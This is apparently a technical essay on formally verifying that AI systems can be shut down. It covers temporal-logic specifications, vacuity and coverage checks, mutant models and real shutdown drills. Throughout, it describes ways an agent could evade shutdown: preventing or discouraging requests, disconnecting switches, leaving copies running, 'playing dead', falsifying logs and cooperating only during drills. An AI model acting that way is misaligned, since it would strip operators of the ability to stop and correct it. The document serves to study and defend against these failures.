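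Soares and colleagues treat preventing a button press and obeying one as separate matters, as does Thornley (2024) in *The shutdown problem*. The formula AG(req → AF off) requires only obedience.

Thornley gives the agent three options. If it leaves the button alone, someone presses it at the next step with probability g. The agent can also lower this probability to f or raise it to h. Model B can represent all three, but the vacuity check detects only the extremes:

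- If f = 0, the transition s0→s1 disappears, and the check reports that *off* is irrelevant.
- If h = 1, the self-loop s0→s0 disappears, and the check reports that *req* is redundant.
- For any probability in between, both transitions remain and the check gives no warning. An agent that lowers the chance of a request from 50 percent to 0.1 percent leaves the model unchanged.

The agent may also act long before anyone would request shutdown. Thornley proves that, under certain conditions, patient agents will accept worse outcomes at earlier steps to influence the button later, and that the more patient the agent is, the worse the outcomes it will accept.

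Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define conditions that cover both obedience and prevention. Their running example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. The chatbot can shape the conversation so that the person doesn't want to leave, or it can open a new window when told to stop. In their model, the agent makes a decision, the human then requests shutdown or doesn't, and the agent decides whether to obey. They distinguish two kinds of obedience:

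- An agent is obedient if it would certainly shut down were a request inserted, whatever the human would otherwise have done.
- It is obedient "on distribution" if the probability that a request arrives and the agent keeps running is zero. An agent that never receives a request meets this condition automatically.

AG(req → AF off) resembles the second kind. Two models that both pass it vacuously, with the same vacuity warning, behave differently when requests are inserted. In Model B without s0→s1, an inserted request moves the system from s0 to s1 and then to s2, so the system is obedient. In Model C without requests, a request inserted in s3 moves the system to s4 and back to s3, so the system is not obedient.

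In the first model, no request ever arrives, so obedience is not enough there either. Carey and Everitt also require the agent to ensure that the human is *vigilant*. A vigilant human requests shutdown whenever letting the agent continue has a lower expected value than shutting it down, given what the human can observe. The calculation uses the agent's actual policy, so if the agent reports "all is well" during failures too, a vigilant human gives the report little weight. If the human believes the report and makes no request, the human is not vigilant and the agent has failed the condition. A human with less information can still be vigilant by requesting shutdown more often.

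Carey and Everitt's third condition is that shutdown must not be harmful in expectation. Otherwise an agent could make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human would leave it running. They prove that an agent that meets all three conditions has a non-negative expected value for the human. They acknowledge that this requires constant supervision, and that the agent may still manipulate people in other ways if it does enough good to compensate.

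A temporal-logic specification can include part of this with a label *due*, which is true wherever a vigilant operator would request shutdown. If *due* holds in s3, AG(due → AF off) fails in Model C with or without requests, so preventing requests no longer helps the system pass. The label needs a designation, and deciding where it holds requires judging what the system is doing and what the operator can see.

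### Requests as free inputs

Many models treat a request as a free input that can arrive at any step, whatever the system has done. AG(not req) then always fails, so the vacuity check can never report missing requests. Bloem, Chockler and colleagues make the same point about example runs in *Vacuity in synthesis* (2021). If requests are inputs, every system has a run that contains a request, so finding such a run gives no information about the system.

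Free inputs are useful for testing obedience because they have the same effect as inserting requests. Putting the requests back into the altered Model C restores the original, in which AG(req → AF off) fails. But a model with free inputs can't represent an agent that prevents requests. Testing for that requires a second model, in which the agent's actions can affect whether a request arrives.

It also helps to establish whether the agent is responsible for the missing requests. Gurfinkel and Chechik mention a check, for models divided into a system and its environment, that detects whether the environment alone makes a formula true. If it does, the modeller may have forgotten to include the requests. If the formula passes only once the agent is added, the agent's behaviour contributes to the pass and is worth examining.

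### A shutdown path only the agent can take

Suppose Model C keeps its requests and gains a transition s3→s2, which represents the agent's decision to shut itself down. AG EF off now passes because s4 leads to s3 and s3 leads to s2. The operator is no better off, since only the agent can choose the new transition.

Kupferman and Vardi illustrate the problem in *Module Checking* with two drinks machines. One chooses between coffee and tea by itself, and the other lets the customer choose. Ordinary model checking finds that AG EF tea is true for both machines. But if every customer of the second machine chooses coffee, it will never serve tea. A formula with E treats every choice in the model as available, whether the machine or the customer makes it.

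Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) distinguishes the choices of different players. *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, replaces CTL's A and E with an operator that names a set of players. The formula ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F off is true in a state if the operator has a strategy that leads to *off* whatever the other players do. A strategy is a rule that selects a move for every possible history of states. CTL's E corresponds to naming all the players, who then cooperate, and A corresponds to naming none.

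Alur and colleagues give the example of a computer in which several processors share memory. The CTL specification that a processor can always eventually read and write requires only that the processors can cooperate to let it do so, which they call collaborative possibility. Their ATL version requires adversarial possibility, which means that the processor can get access whatever the others do.

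To apply ATL to Model C, we must specify the operator's and agent's moves. In s0 and s3, the operator can request shutdown or wait. The agent can keep working in either state. It can also disconnect the switch in s0 and, if the model has s3→s2, shut itself down in s3. Suppose that a request in s0 takes effect even if the agent tries to disconnect the switch at the same time, and that the agent's own shutdown in s3 takes effect whatever the operator does.

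To find the states where ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F off is true, we mark s2 and then s1, which leads only to s2. We also mark s0, because the operator can make s1 the next state by making a request there. We can't mark s3, because the agent can carry on whether or not the operator makes a request, and we can't mark s4, which leads only to s3. Since the system can reach s3, AG ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F off fails. The table compares this formula with the CTL version and the corresponding formula for the agent.

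| Model | AG EF off | AG ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F off | AG ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F off |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | true | true | false |
| C | false | false | false |
| C with s3→s2 | true | false | true |

The formula AG EF off gives the same result for Model B, where only the operator can cause shutdown, and for the altered Model C, where only the agent can always cause it.

The result in s0 depends on the timing assumption. If disconnecting the switch takes effect before a simultaneous request, the agent can always avoid shutdown from s0, so ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F off is false there too. The CTL model has the same transitions under either assumption, so it can't express this race between the operator and the agent.

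ATL can also express that the operator is always able to make a request: AG(run → ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F req). This formula is false if the agent blocks every message, but it holds if the agent persuades the operator not to send one, because the operator could still do so. Ruling out persuasion requires something like the vigilance condition.

Checking an ATL formula takes time proportional to the size of the model and the length of the formula. Kupferman and Vardi's method is also linear for formulas of the form AG EF p, but checking an arbitrary CTL formula against every possible behaviour of another party can take exponential time. Ordinary model checking gives the right answer when every path quantifier is A, as in AG(req → AF off).

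ATL results are also more likely than EF results to hold after engineers add components. If one component can force shutdown on its own, it can still do so in a larger system that contains it. An EF result may no longer hold, because the path may depend on a choice that a new component can block.

These results assume that the players know which state they are in, but an operator may not know that the switch has been disconnected. Suppose there are two switches, one for s0 and one for s3, and using the wrong one locks both permanently. The operator can always turn the system off if they know the state, but otherwise has to guess which switch to use. Alur and colleagues show that, in general, no algorithm can check ATL formulas for players with only partial information, although one special case is decidable in exponential time.

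### Fixing the agent's policy first

Alternatively, we can specify the agent's policy before checking the formula and remove every transition the policy never takes. If the agent always carries on in s3, we delete s3→s2. This restores the original Model C, in which AG EF off correctly fails.

Now suppose the agent shuts itself down one step after each request it receives in s4. With an extra state to record that a request has just arrived, the model satisfies both AG EF off and AG(req → AF off). The operator can cause a shutdown by requesting one, but only because the agent cooperates. AG ⟨⟨op⟩⟩F off still fails in the ATL game, where the agent may choose differently.

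An ATL proof remains valid if the agent's policy changes, but few systems will pass if every shutdown goes through the agent's own software. Fixing the policy allows a cooperative agent to pass, but the engineers then need an accurate description of what the agent does, and a neural network doesn't come with one that a model checker can use. The description can become outdated after further training or even a new prompt. In the tests that Thorstad reviews, whether current models accepted shutdown depended partly on their instructions. A team could require both an ATL proof that the operator can cut the power and, for orderly shutdown, a proof about the agent's policy.

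### A shutdown path that depends on chance

In the next version of Model C, the disconnected system has a 0.001 chance of crashing at each step in s3 or s4. A crash leads to s2, where the system really is off. AG EF off passes because the system can reach s2 from every state.

In any finite model where probabilities determine every step, AG EF *off* guarantees that the system will eventually be off with probability 1. If the model has N states, the system reaches *off* within N steps from any reachable state with probability at least c, for some c > 0. The probability of avoiding *off* for k periods of N steps is then at most (1 − c)^k, which approaches zero as k increases.

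But shutdown may take far too long. The probability of a crash within 10 steps is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1 percent. The average wait is 1,000 steps, and the probability of shutdown takes 4,603 steps to reach 99 percent. A request makes no difference, because a crash is equally likely in s3 and s4.

Adding probability without a deadline makes the specification worse. AG(req → AF off) still fails in this model because the system could alternate between s3 and s4 forever, although such a run has probability zero. If an engineer dismisses the counterexample for that reason and checks AG(req → P≥1[F off]) instead, the specification passes.

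Probabilistic CTL can combine a probability bound with a deadline:

AG(req → P≥0.99[F≤10 off]).

This formula requires that, after every request, the system is off within 10 steps with probability at least 0.99. Model B passes because the system shuts down at the next step. The model with crashes fails in s4, where that probability is about 1 percent. Crashes alone would satisfy the formula only if their probability were about 37 percent per step.

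Both numbers need justification from outside the model. If a step represents one tool call, ten steps could take seconds or hours, so the deadline has to refer to real time or a known maximum step duration. If the agent can influence the probability, for example by protecting itself against crashes, the bound should hold for the least favourable policy.

A deadline also makes the guarantee less sensitive to errors in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues' bound for such errors falls to zero over an unlimited future. With an error probability of 0.001 per step, the bound is about 99 percent for the 10 steps after a request, provided the model was accurate up to the request.

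### A shutdown path that exists only in the abstraction

Engineers often simplify a model to make it small enough to check, since each additional proposition can double the number of states. Suppose they leave *cut* out of Model C. States s0 and s3 now have the same labels, as do s1 and s4, so the engineers merge each pair. They keep a transition between two merged states if any of the original states had it:

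| Transition in the merged model | Original states that have it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Working → working | s0 and s3 | certain |
| Working → request received | s0 and s3 | certain |
| Request received → off | s1 only | possible |
| Request received → working | s4 only | possible |
| Off → off | s2 | certain |

AG EF off passes in this model. The path to shutdown goes from "working" to "request received" to "off". But a system in s3 can only follow the first step, to s4, and the second step is available only from s1. The merged model has joined parts of two different runs into a path that the disconnected system can't take. (Merging states did no such harm in the three-state version of Model A, because there the merged states could make the same moves.)

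The merged model over-approximates Model C: it allows everything Model C can do and possibly more. If a formula's path quantifiers are all A and it holds in the merged model, it also holds in Model C, because every run of Model C has a counterpart in the merged model. AG(req → AF off) is such a formula, and it fails in the merged model, so the engineers get no false assurance from it. A formula with E can hold in the merged model solely because of a run that Model C lacks.

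Dalrymple and colleagues' definition of guaranteed-safe AI requires the world model to include all relevant future effects and, where feasible, to over-approximate the range of what could happen. This is cautious when the specification forbids harm, because extra possibilities can only make the proof harder. But AG EF off requires only that some path to shutdown exist from every reachable state, and an extra possibility can supply that path. If the modeller adds a technician who might cut the power, the formula can hold even if no such technician exists.

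Treating human behaviour as nondeterministic, as they also suggest, creates a related difficulty. If the verifier checks each possible operator behaviour separately, and one of them is never to request shutdown, even Model B fails AG EF off, because that behaviour removes s0→s1. If all the behaviours are combined in one model, the formula is too easy to satisfy, because E requires only one path to off, and that path can rely on whichever behaviour is most helpful. The ATL formula avoids both problems by letting the operator choose a strategy while other people and the agent may do anything the model allows.

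Separating certain transitions from possible ones makes abstraction sound for both kinds of quantifier. Kupferman and Vardi mention an early version by Larsen and Thomsen, called modal transition systems. In the table, a transition is certain if all the merged original states have it and possible if at least one does. A model checker can then evaluate "on all paths" over the possible transitions and "on some path" over the certain ones:

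1. EF off is definitely true in a state if certain transitions lead from there to *off*.
2. It is definitely false if not even possible transitions lead there.
3. Otherwise the result is unknown.

From "working", the transitions that are certain to exist lead only to "working" and "request received", while possible ones also lead to "off". AG EF off is therefore unknown in the merged model, so the engineers can tell that they have left out something important. Separating only s1 from s4 leaves the result unknown, because the model still wouldn't specify which of them can follow the merged working state. Separating only s0 from s3 also leaves it unknown. The engineers have to separate both pairs, which amounts to restoring *cut*, and AG EF off then fails.

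This method addresses abstraction but doesn't account for who controls a transition. A transition that only the agent can choose may still be certain in this sense, because every original state has it. Godefroid's *Reasoning about Abstract Open Systems with Generalized Module Checking* presents a framework for checking abstract models of systems that interact with an environment. Both problems can occur together in such models.

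### When an algorithm builds the system

In reactive synthesis, engineers write only the specification, and an algorithm constructs a system that satisfies it. The algorithm may therefore build a system that satisfies the specification only vacuously. Bloem and colleagues give the example G(req → F grant), which requires that every request eventually receives a grant. A system with a single state that always issues grants satisfies this formula, and a synthesis tool may correctly return it. Given G(req → F off), the tool may likewise return a system that is permanently off.

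A synthesis tool treats requests as inputs outside the system's control, so it can't satisfy the formula by preventing them. Rewarding an agent during training for satisfying the same formula doesn't rule this out if the agent's behaviour affects whether people make requests.

Bloem and colleagues exclude vacuous systems by adding requirements to the specification. For each proposition in the formula, the system must have at least one interesting witness, the kind of run that a vacuity check returns as a counterexample. For G(req → F off), replacing *req* with *true* gives GF off, which means the system is off infinitely often. The witness is therefore a run in which the system eventually stays on forever. Requiring such a run excludes the system that is always off.

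One witness may not be enough, so the method can also search for a less vacuous system. The new system must keep every interesting witness of the old one on the same input sequence, and add at least one more. The search continues until no improvement is possible with the permitted number of states.

The researchers tested the method on three arbiters, which are controllers that share a resource between two clients. They removed some of the requirements from each complete specification and ran the synthesis on the rest. In all three cases, the resulting system satisfied the complete specification after one to four rounds. The researchers emphasise that this is not guaranteed in general, and the method was slower on average than ordinary synthesis. Results from three small arbiters are also weak evidence about AI systems.

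Preferring less vacuous systems can go wrong when the specification is about shutdown. Bloem and colleagues prove that one of the least vacuous systems for G(req → F grant) issues a grant after each request and then stops granting until the next request. Replacing *grant* with *off* gives a system that turns off after a request and then turns itself on again. This system counts as less vacuous than one that stays off, because it has more runs in which it eventually stays on forever. Adding G(off → X off) to the specification rules out the restart.

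Some formulas, such as (G req) → (F off), have no least vacuous system. This formula requires shutdown only if the request continues forever. For a formula of this form, the researchers construct an infinite series of systems, each of which waits through one more step of an uninterrupted request before responding and is less vacuous than the one before. For shutdown, this means the operator has to hold the button down longer with each successive system. The formula G(req → X off) removes the option to delay by requiring shutdown at the step after each request.

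## Testing what the proposition means

A label such as *ack* or *interv* can be wrong even if every transition in the model is right. Engineers can look for such errors without changing the model by checking a few additional short formulas about the label. These checks can't reveal errors that the model and the label share. To find those, someone has to look at concrete situations and the real system.

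### Contrast and trigger tests

A label for intervention states should be true in some reachable states and false in others. If AG EF p passes, p is true in at least one reachable state, so the remaining part of this contrast test is to check whether p is ever false. If AG p also passes, p is never false, which is a sign that the label may be wrong. AG interv, for example, passes in Models A, B and C.

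The test does not flag p if p is false in even one reachable state. If the screen sleeps in s0, AG interv fails and the test does not flag *interv*, although *interv* is still true in four states of Model A where the system is working.

The trigger test checks whether a request can arrive. Its simplest form, EF req, fails exactly when AG(not req) holds, so for AG(req → AF off) it repeats part of the vacuity check. It adds information for AG EF off, where the vacuity check never gives a warning. If AG EF off passes and EF req fails, every path to shutdown in the model gets there without a request, and the engineers should find out who or what starts the shutdown.

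EF req requires only one possible request, counted from the initial state. The stronger AG EF req requires that a request stay possible from every reachable state. That is too strong for Model B, where no request can arrive after the system has shut down and none is needed. Adding the condition *run* fixes this:

| Formula | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| EF req | true | true | true |
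| AG EF req | false | false | false |
| AG(run → EF req) | false | true | true |

AG(run → EF req) fails in Model A because in s5 a copy is acting and nobody can ask it to stop. The formula holds in Model C, where requests keep arriving but the disconnected system ignores them, so passing this trigger test is not evidence that a system obeys requests.

The label *req* can also be mis-grounded. Suppose it means that the system has accepted a shutdown message. Then a system that discards the operator's messages never has to obey them, and EF req still passes if the system can accept a shutdown message from anyone else.

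### What must follow from being shut down

Consequence tests start from a list, which engineers should write before they look at the labels, of what has to be true once the system has been shut down. Two items belong on almost any such list:

- The system takes no further action: AG(p → not run).
- The system does not come back without the operator: AG(p → AG p).

The first formula fails for *ack* in Model A, with the run s0, s3, s4, s5 as the counterexample. It fails for *interv* at once, in s0. It can't fail for *off*, because *off* is defined as "not run" and the formula only compares the label with its own definition. A real test of *off* needs a variable from another source, such as a power reading, which Model A doesn't have.

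AG(p → AG p) passes in Model A for all three labels. *Interv* passes because it never becomes false. The formula is too strict if the operator may restart the system. Suppose we add a state s7 to Model B, labelled *run* and *restart*, with transitions s2→s7 and s7→s0. AG(off → AG off) now fails, but AG(off → AX(off or restart)) passes. The second formula would fail if the system could also wake itself with a timer, but only if *restart* means that the operator ordered the restart. If *restart* means merely that the system has restarted, the formula passes even with the timer.

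In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) define shutdown as permanent. They represent it by a set of "safe" states, chosen by the modeller, that the agent can't leave. In these states the agent may have switched itself off, handed control to humans for the rest of the run, or taken some other irreversible action. The modeller can also require that the agent has created no remote subagents, though Gunter and colleagues note that this may be difficult to quantify. Without the subagent requirement s5 would qualify, so permanence can't be the only consequence on the list.

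Permanence does exclude what they call "playing dead". In their example, good policies originally lead to a safe terminal state. Every transition into that state is then redirected to a near-copy of it, from which the agent can escape with a small probability δ at each step. By their measure of distance the two settings are almost the same, yet in the new one no nearly optimal policy ever reaches the safe state. If a modeller labels the near-copy p, AG(p → AG p) fails however small δ is, because CTL counts every possible transition. Watching the system is a much less reliable test. If δ is 1 in 10,000, an observer who watches for 1,000 steps will see no escape about 90 percent of the time.

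Gunter and colleagues also prove a positive result. If near-optimal agents shut down within a certain average time in one setting, they still do so, at most one step later on average, in any sufficiently similar setting where the safe states are isolated. The result covers a narrower range of near-optimal agents in the second setting. A safe state is isolated if no other state lies within a certain distance of it. The distance between two states depends on their rewards and on what can happen next. For two states that lead only to themselves, it is the difference between their rewards. If the model gives the copy's activity the same reward as inactivity, the distance between s2 and s5 is therefore zero and the theorem doesn't apply.

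### Why reachable states are not enough

AG(ack → not run) fails in Model A but passes in Model B. Both models have the same label and the same state s5, where *ack* and *run* are both true. But Model B has no transition from s0 to s3, so the system can't reach s5, and AG covers only reachable states.

The wrong label does no harm in Model B as it stands, because *ack* and *off* agree on every reachable state. The harm comes after the label has passed its tests, when somebody adds the missing transition or the real switch turns out to be easier to disconnect than the modeller thought. Engineers should therefore check consequences over every state of the model, including unreachable ones. For AG(ack → not run), this means dropping AG and searching for any state labelled both *ack* and *run*. For AG(p → AG p), it means treating every state as a possible initial state.

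| Test | *off* | *ack* | *interv* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG p in Model A (a pass is an alarm) | fails | fails | passes |
| AG(p → not run) in Model A | passes by definition | fails in s5 | fails in s0 |
| AG(p → not run) in Model B | passes by definition | passes | fails in s0 |
| p → not run, over all six states of Model B | passes by definition | fails in s5 | fails in all but s2 |
| AG(p → AG p) in Model A | passes | passes | passes |

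The set of "all states" depends on how the engineers wrote the model. Model B lists six states. Larger models usually consist of variables and rules for changing them, so every combination of values is a state. The four labels *run*, *req*, *ack* and *cut* have 16 combinations, and both *run* and *ack* are true in four of them, so the test fails unless something rules those four out. If the engineers believe that the routine can never report success while the system is acting, they can add this as an explicit assumption, which other people can dispute. If they don't believe it, *ack* is the wrong label.

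### One run for each terminal component

The formula AG EF p holds in a finite model exactly if every reachable terminal component contains a p-state. Engineers can therefore have a program find these components and print, for each one, a shortest path from the initial state to a p-state inside it. A person then has to read only the last state of each path and decide whether it is a shutdown.

In Model A there are two components to look at:

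| Label | Path into {s2} | Path into {s5} |
|---|---|---|
| *off* | s0, s1, s2 | none, so AG EF off fails |
| *ack* | s0, s1, s2 | s0, s3, s4, s5, where a copy acts |
| *interv* | s0, s1, s2 | s0, s3, s4, s5, where a copy acts |

This finds the run to s5 that the ordinary interesting witness for *ack* missed, provided that the printout includes every label in the model.

If the person accepts one p-state in every reachable terminal component as a genuine shutdown, then by the same theorem a genuine shutdown is reachable from every reachable state, even if p is wrong everywhere else. If the person rejects a state, the program can offer another p-state from the same component. If none is left, the specification passed only because p mislabels states in that component as shutdowns.

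AG(req → AF p) requires checking more states, because each run after a request may reach a different p-state first, and all of these first p-states must be genuine. For *ack* in Model A, they are s2 and s5. For *interv*, they are s1 and s4, the states where the request arrives.

A large model may have thousands of terminal components. Engineers can group the final states by their labels and inspect one from each group, but this assumes that states with the same labels are alike. The three-state version of Model A has no label for the copy, so its only path (t0, t1, t2) looks like a normal shutdown.

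### Sanity checks in a working tool

Some verification tools run related checks automatically. One is Certora's Prover, which checks smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. Its users write rules made up of assumptions and assertions. According to Certora's *Vacuity*, the Prover by default marks a rule as verified if no run satisfies its assumptions, even though that result is meaningless.

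Certora's *Rule Sanity Checks* describes the options for catching this and similar mistakes:

- The vacuity check ignores the user's assertions and tests whether any run reaches the end of the rule. A rule that assumes x is above 2 and also below 1 fails this check.
- The tautology check looks for assertions that are true even without the assumptions, such as "x is less than 2, or x is at least 2".
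- The trivial-invariant check looks for invariants that hold in all possible states and not just in the reachable ones.
- The assertion-structure check flags "p implies q" if p is always false, p is always true or q is always true whenever a run gets there.
- The redundancy check flags an assumption that excludes nothing the earlier ones hadn't already excluded.

According to Certora's *Checking Specifications*, the vacuity check adds "assert false" to the end of each rule. If the rule still passes, no run reaches the assertion. The cause can be hard to see. In one of Certora's examples, a rule deposits money, transfers it, and asserts that the recipient's balance is positive. The rule uses the same transaction settings for both calls, but a deposit fails if the attached payment is zero and a transfer fails if it isn't, so no run completes both.

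A rule's name does not guarantee that the rule checks what the name describes. The rule *something_is_always_transferred* should compare a balance before and after a transfer, but its writer compared the later balance with itself. The assertion is therefore a tautology, which holds whatever the transfer does. The formula AG(off → not run) has the same defect.

Certora also has a test, meant for the start of a project, that finds functions that fail on every input. Any rule that calls such a function is vacuous. Certora's *Built-in Rules* attributes these failures mainly to the tool's configuration. For shutdown, the equivalent is to check EF req first, in case the modeller has set up the environment wrongly.

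In its basic mode, the Prover runs only the vacuity and trivial-invariant checks. Certora calls vacuous rules almost certainly incorrect, but not every rule that the advanced mode flags is incorrect, so it recommends starting with the basic mode. For example, a rule that assumes x > 3 and then x > 2 proves exactly what it would prove without the second assumption. Certora's other example, "if x < 5 then x ≥ 0", is true of any unsigned integer. The writer may have meant to allow negative numbers, in which case the rule is wrong, or may just have written more than was necessary. A shutdown timer is meant to make *req* redundant, so engineers who work on shutdown also have to read the advanced mode's warnings one by one.

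Certora flags an invariant as trivial if it holds in every possible state, regardless of the program's behaviour. The flag is usually a warning, but it is a good sign when the formula tests what a label means, unless the formula is true by definition. A consequence such as "if *ack*, then not *run*" should hold in every state, because the meaning of a label shouldn't depend on which states the system reaches.

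Certora says its vacuity check is useful but not a good measure of coverage. Certora refers users to tests with mutants, which are copies of the program that each contain a deliberate fault.

### Situations labelled by hand

All the tests so far take the model and its labels as input. If two companies derive the three-state model from their shutdown logs, every test gives them the same result, even if only one company's routine leaves copies running. The tests also cannot find the copy in s5 if the modeller applies *run* only to the original process.

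The missing information has to come from outside. One source is a set of concrete situations, described in ordinary language, which people sort into "shut down" and "not shut down" before anyone computes the label. These are made-up cases for Model A, in which *run* means that the system or a copy of it is acting:

| Situation | People's judgement | *ack* | *off* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The routine reports success and nothing is running anywhere | shut down | true | true |
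| The routine reports success and a copy is running on a rented server | not shut down | true | false |
| A technician pulls the plug before the routine can report | shut down | false | true, but Model A has no such state |
| The routine reports success and a script that the system wrote goes on sending emails | not shut down | true | unclear |
| The process is suspended and will resume at 6 a.m. | people disagree | false | true until 6 a.m., but Model A has no such state |

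The rented server case shows the error in *ack*. The pulled plug case shows a different error, since *ack* is false although the system is off, and it also shows a gap in the model. The script can't be labelled until someone decides whether it counts as part of the system, so the designation of *run* is too vague. If people disagree about a case, as they may about the suspended process, the requirement itself is unsettled, and changing the labels won't help.

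The first two cases matter most for the three-state model because both correspond to t2, but people classify them differently. A labelling function assigns one value to each state, so none on that model can match both judgements. This proves that the model lacks a variable, which no formula could have shown.

The method fails if reviewers judge the cases using the same evidence as the label. A reviewer who sees only the log entry "shutdown complete" will agree with *ack* every time. Reviewers need descriptions of what is physically happening, and it helps if they have never seen the labelling function.

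Random samples are of limited use here. If people agree with the label in all 300 randomly chosen cases, the error rate is probably below 1 percent (at 95 percent confidence), but a single wrong label in a terminal component can make AG EF p pass. A better test set adds the final states from the witness inspection and cases from past incidents.

Gunter and colleagues suggest a similar method for measuring how often an agent ends up safe. In principle, one can draw starting states at random, run the agent from each until it reaches a recurrent state (one it will keep returning to), and check whether that state is safe. In a finite model, recurrent states lie in terminal components, so this samples the states that matter most to AG EF p, though it favours those the agent usually reaches. If software checks safety by reading *ack*, the result has the same error as the label.

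### Shutdown drills

In a shutdown drill, the operator shuts down the real system at an ordinary moment, through the channel they would use in an emergency. Other people then check whether its activity has ended, using instruments that the shutdown routine and the system can't write to. They might use a power meter on the server racks, network traffic records, the login history of the system's accounts and bills from cloud providers. They record the value of *ack* at the same times and compare it with this evidence.

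Such measurements can show that a label is wrong even when it looks purely physical. An engineer might define *unpowered* as "the grid connection is open". *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley et al., 2026) points out that in two recent events, on-site backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. Under the engineer's definition, *unpowered* would have been true while the processors were still running, an error that a meter at the processors would have detected.

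Colgan and colleagues describe six ways of stopping an AI system, from monitoring it to cutting off its electricity, and why each might fail. Revoking credentials may not work if the agent has some that no human knows about, and shutting down the model may not work if copies are running on machines the developer doesn't control. Both are good cases for the hand-labelled set. In their hypothetical example, an agent also gives its operator falsified logs, so the operator's monitoring shows nothing, and a drill that relied on those logs would be no better than a proof about *ack*.

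Drills also give real values for deadlines. The Next Web (2026) describes the process OpenAI used in September 2026, after the July breakout, while its engineers were building automated shutdown. Automated alerts paged researchers and security engineers, who paused the activity if they couldn't establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false positive. An agent that makes one tool call per second could make 1,800 calls in that time. A drill would measure how long the whole process takes, including the time between the order to pause and the agent's last call.

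A discussion exercise can't replace this kind of test, because no machine has to stop. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members in a simulated crisis. Such sessions can still show whether officials would order a shutdown in time.

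Lawmakers have begun to distinguish a report that a system has shut down from the shutdown itself. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives by Representative Ted Lieu, would require a company that receives an emergency shutdown order to confirm that it has complied. The Department of Homeland Security would then have to verify this by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic review. In the terms of Model A, the company supplies *ack* and the department checks *off*. But the department would check only after a real incident, and the bill doesn't require drills. Recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would require companies to have "verified" protocols for shutting down their models. If a proof about a return value counted as verification,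 a company could meet this requirement with Model A.

Drills also have limits. Ten successful drills are consistent, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to 26 percent. Operators start drills only from states they are willing to put the system in, and those states rarely include a disconnected switch. A capable system may also recognise a drill and cooperate only then. Observers may stop watching too soon. If an agent pretends to have shut down and then escapes with probability 1 in 10,000 per step, they would need to watch for about 30,000 steps to have a 95 percent chance of catching it.

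Engineers can at least test whether their instruments would detect a copy. Before the drill, one of them starts a harmless job on another machine, under one of the system's accounts, without telling the people who will check that the system is off. If the checkers declare it off while the job is still running, their procedure would have missed the copy in s5.

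## Testing the specification on models with a broken shutdown channel

A specification that protects shutdown should fail when shutdown is broken. Engineers can test this by copying the world model, putting one fault into the copy's shutdown channel and running the model checker again. If the specification still passes on the faulty copy, it doesn't exclude that fault.

### Three faults in Model B

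AG EF off, AG EF ack and AG EF interv all hold in Model B, where shutdown works. (*Interv* is the broad label that also counts a working operator's screen.) Three mutants separate them:

- Mutant 1 replaces s1→s2 with s1→s5. The shutdown routine reports success, but a copy of the system runs on.
- Mutant 2 adds s0→s3, so the switch can be disconnected. This turns Model B back into Model A.
- Mutant 3 replaces s1→s2 with s1→s0. The system ignores the request and goes back to work.

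Each formula holds exactly if every reachable terminal component contains a state with its label, so the components determine all nine results:

| Mutant | Reachable terminal components | AG EF off | AG EF ack | AG EF interv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {s5} | false | true | true |
| 2 | {s2} and {s5} | false | true | true |
| 3 | {s0, s1} | false | false | true |

In s5, *ack* is true and *off* is false, which accounts for the first two rows. In Mutant 3, s0 and s1 lead only to themselves and each other, and neither is labeled *off* or *ack*, so neither label can be reached from them. The proposition *interv* is true in all six states, so no change to the transitions can make AG EF interv fail. The request form, AG(req → AF p), gives the same nine results.

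The vacuity check reported all three passes in Model B as non-vacuous. Mutant 1 shows that a proof of AG EF ack would also have succeeded for a system that leaves a copy running after every shutdown.

### Coverage metrics

Chip designers developed this kind of test to measure how complete a specification is. Hoskote, Kam and colleagues at Intel pointed out in *Coverage estimation for symbolic model checking* (1999) that model checking misses a bug if the behaviour it causes violates none of the verified properties. Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi restate the Intel group's definition of coverage in *Coverage Metrics for Temporal Logic Model Checking*. A formula that holds in a model *covers* a state with respect to a label if flipping the label's value in that state alone makes the formula false.

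In Model B, flipping *off* in s2 makes AG EF off fail, because {s2} is the only reachable terminal component. Flipping it in s0 or s1 makes no difference, so the formula covers one of the three reachable states. AG EF ack and AG EF interv get the same score when we flip their own labels, provided that *interv* is a single label. Flipping a label shows whether the formula depends on it. Engineers also need to know whether the label depends on shutdown, and they have to change the transitions to find out.

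In *Coverage Metrics for Formal Verification* (2003), Chockler, Kupferman and Vardi include mutants that redirect a transition, as Mutants 1 and 3 do. They also consider mutants that remove something, but removing behaviour can never make a formula false if all its path quantifiers are A. For example, AG(req → AF off) still passes in Model B when s0→s1 is removed. They therefore also check whether the formula passes vacuously in the mutant. Here it does, because no request can arrive, so AG(req → AF off) covers s0→s1 in this second sense. AG EF off doesn't need the extra check, because it contains an E and fails when s0→s1 is removed.

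Model checking every mutant separately can be slow, because with one label flip per state, the time grows with the square of the number of states. The earlier paper by Chockler and colleagues gives an algorithm that shares work between mutants and whose average running time grows only slightly faster than the number of states. It handles all of CTL, including AG EF off, whereas the algorithm from Intel accepts only a restricted class of formulas without E.

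### Vacuity and coverage

In *Sanity checks in formal verification*, Kupferman (2006) argues that vacuity and coverage checks are in many respects "essentially the same". Both repeat the verification after changing only one input, either the formula (vacuity) or the model (coverage).

If a label has no effect on whether a formula holds, flipping it in one state has no effect either. In Model B without s0→s1, for example, AG(req → AF off) is vacuous in *off*, so it covers no state with respect to *off*. But a formula can cover no state without being vacuous. Suppose we replace s2 with two off-states that alternate forever. If we flip *off* in one of them, the other is still reachable, so AG EF off still passes and covers neither state. The pass is not vacuous, because AG EF false fails.

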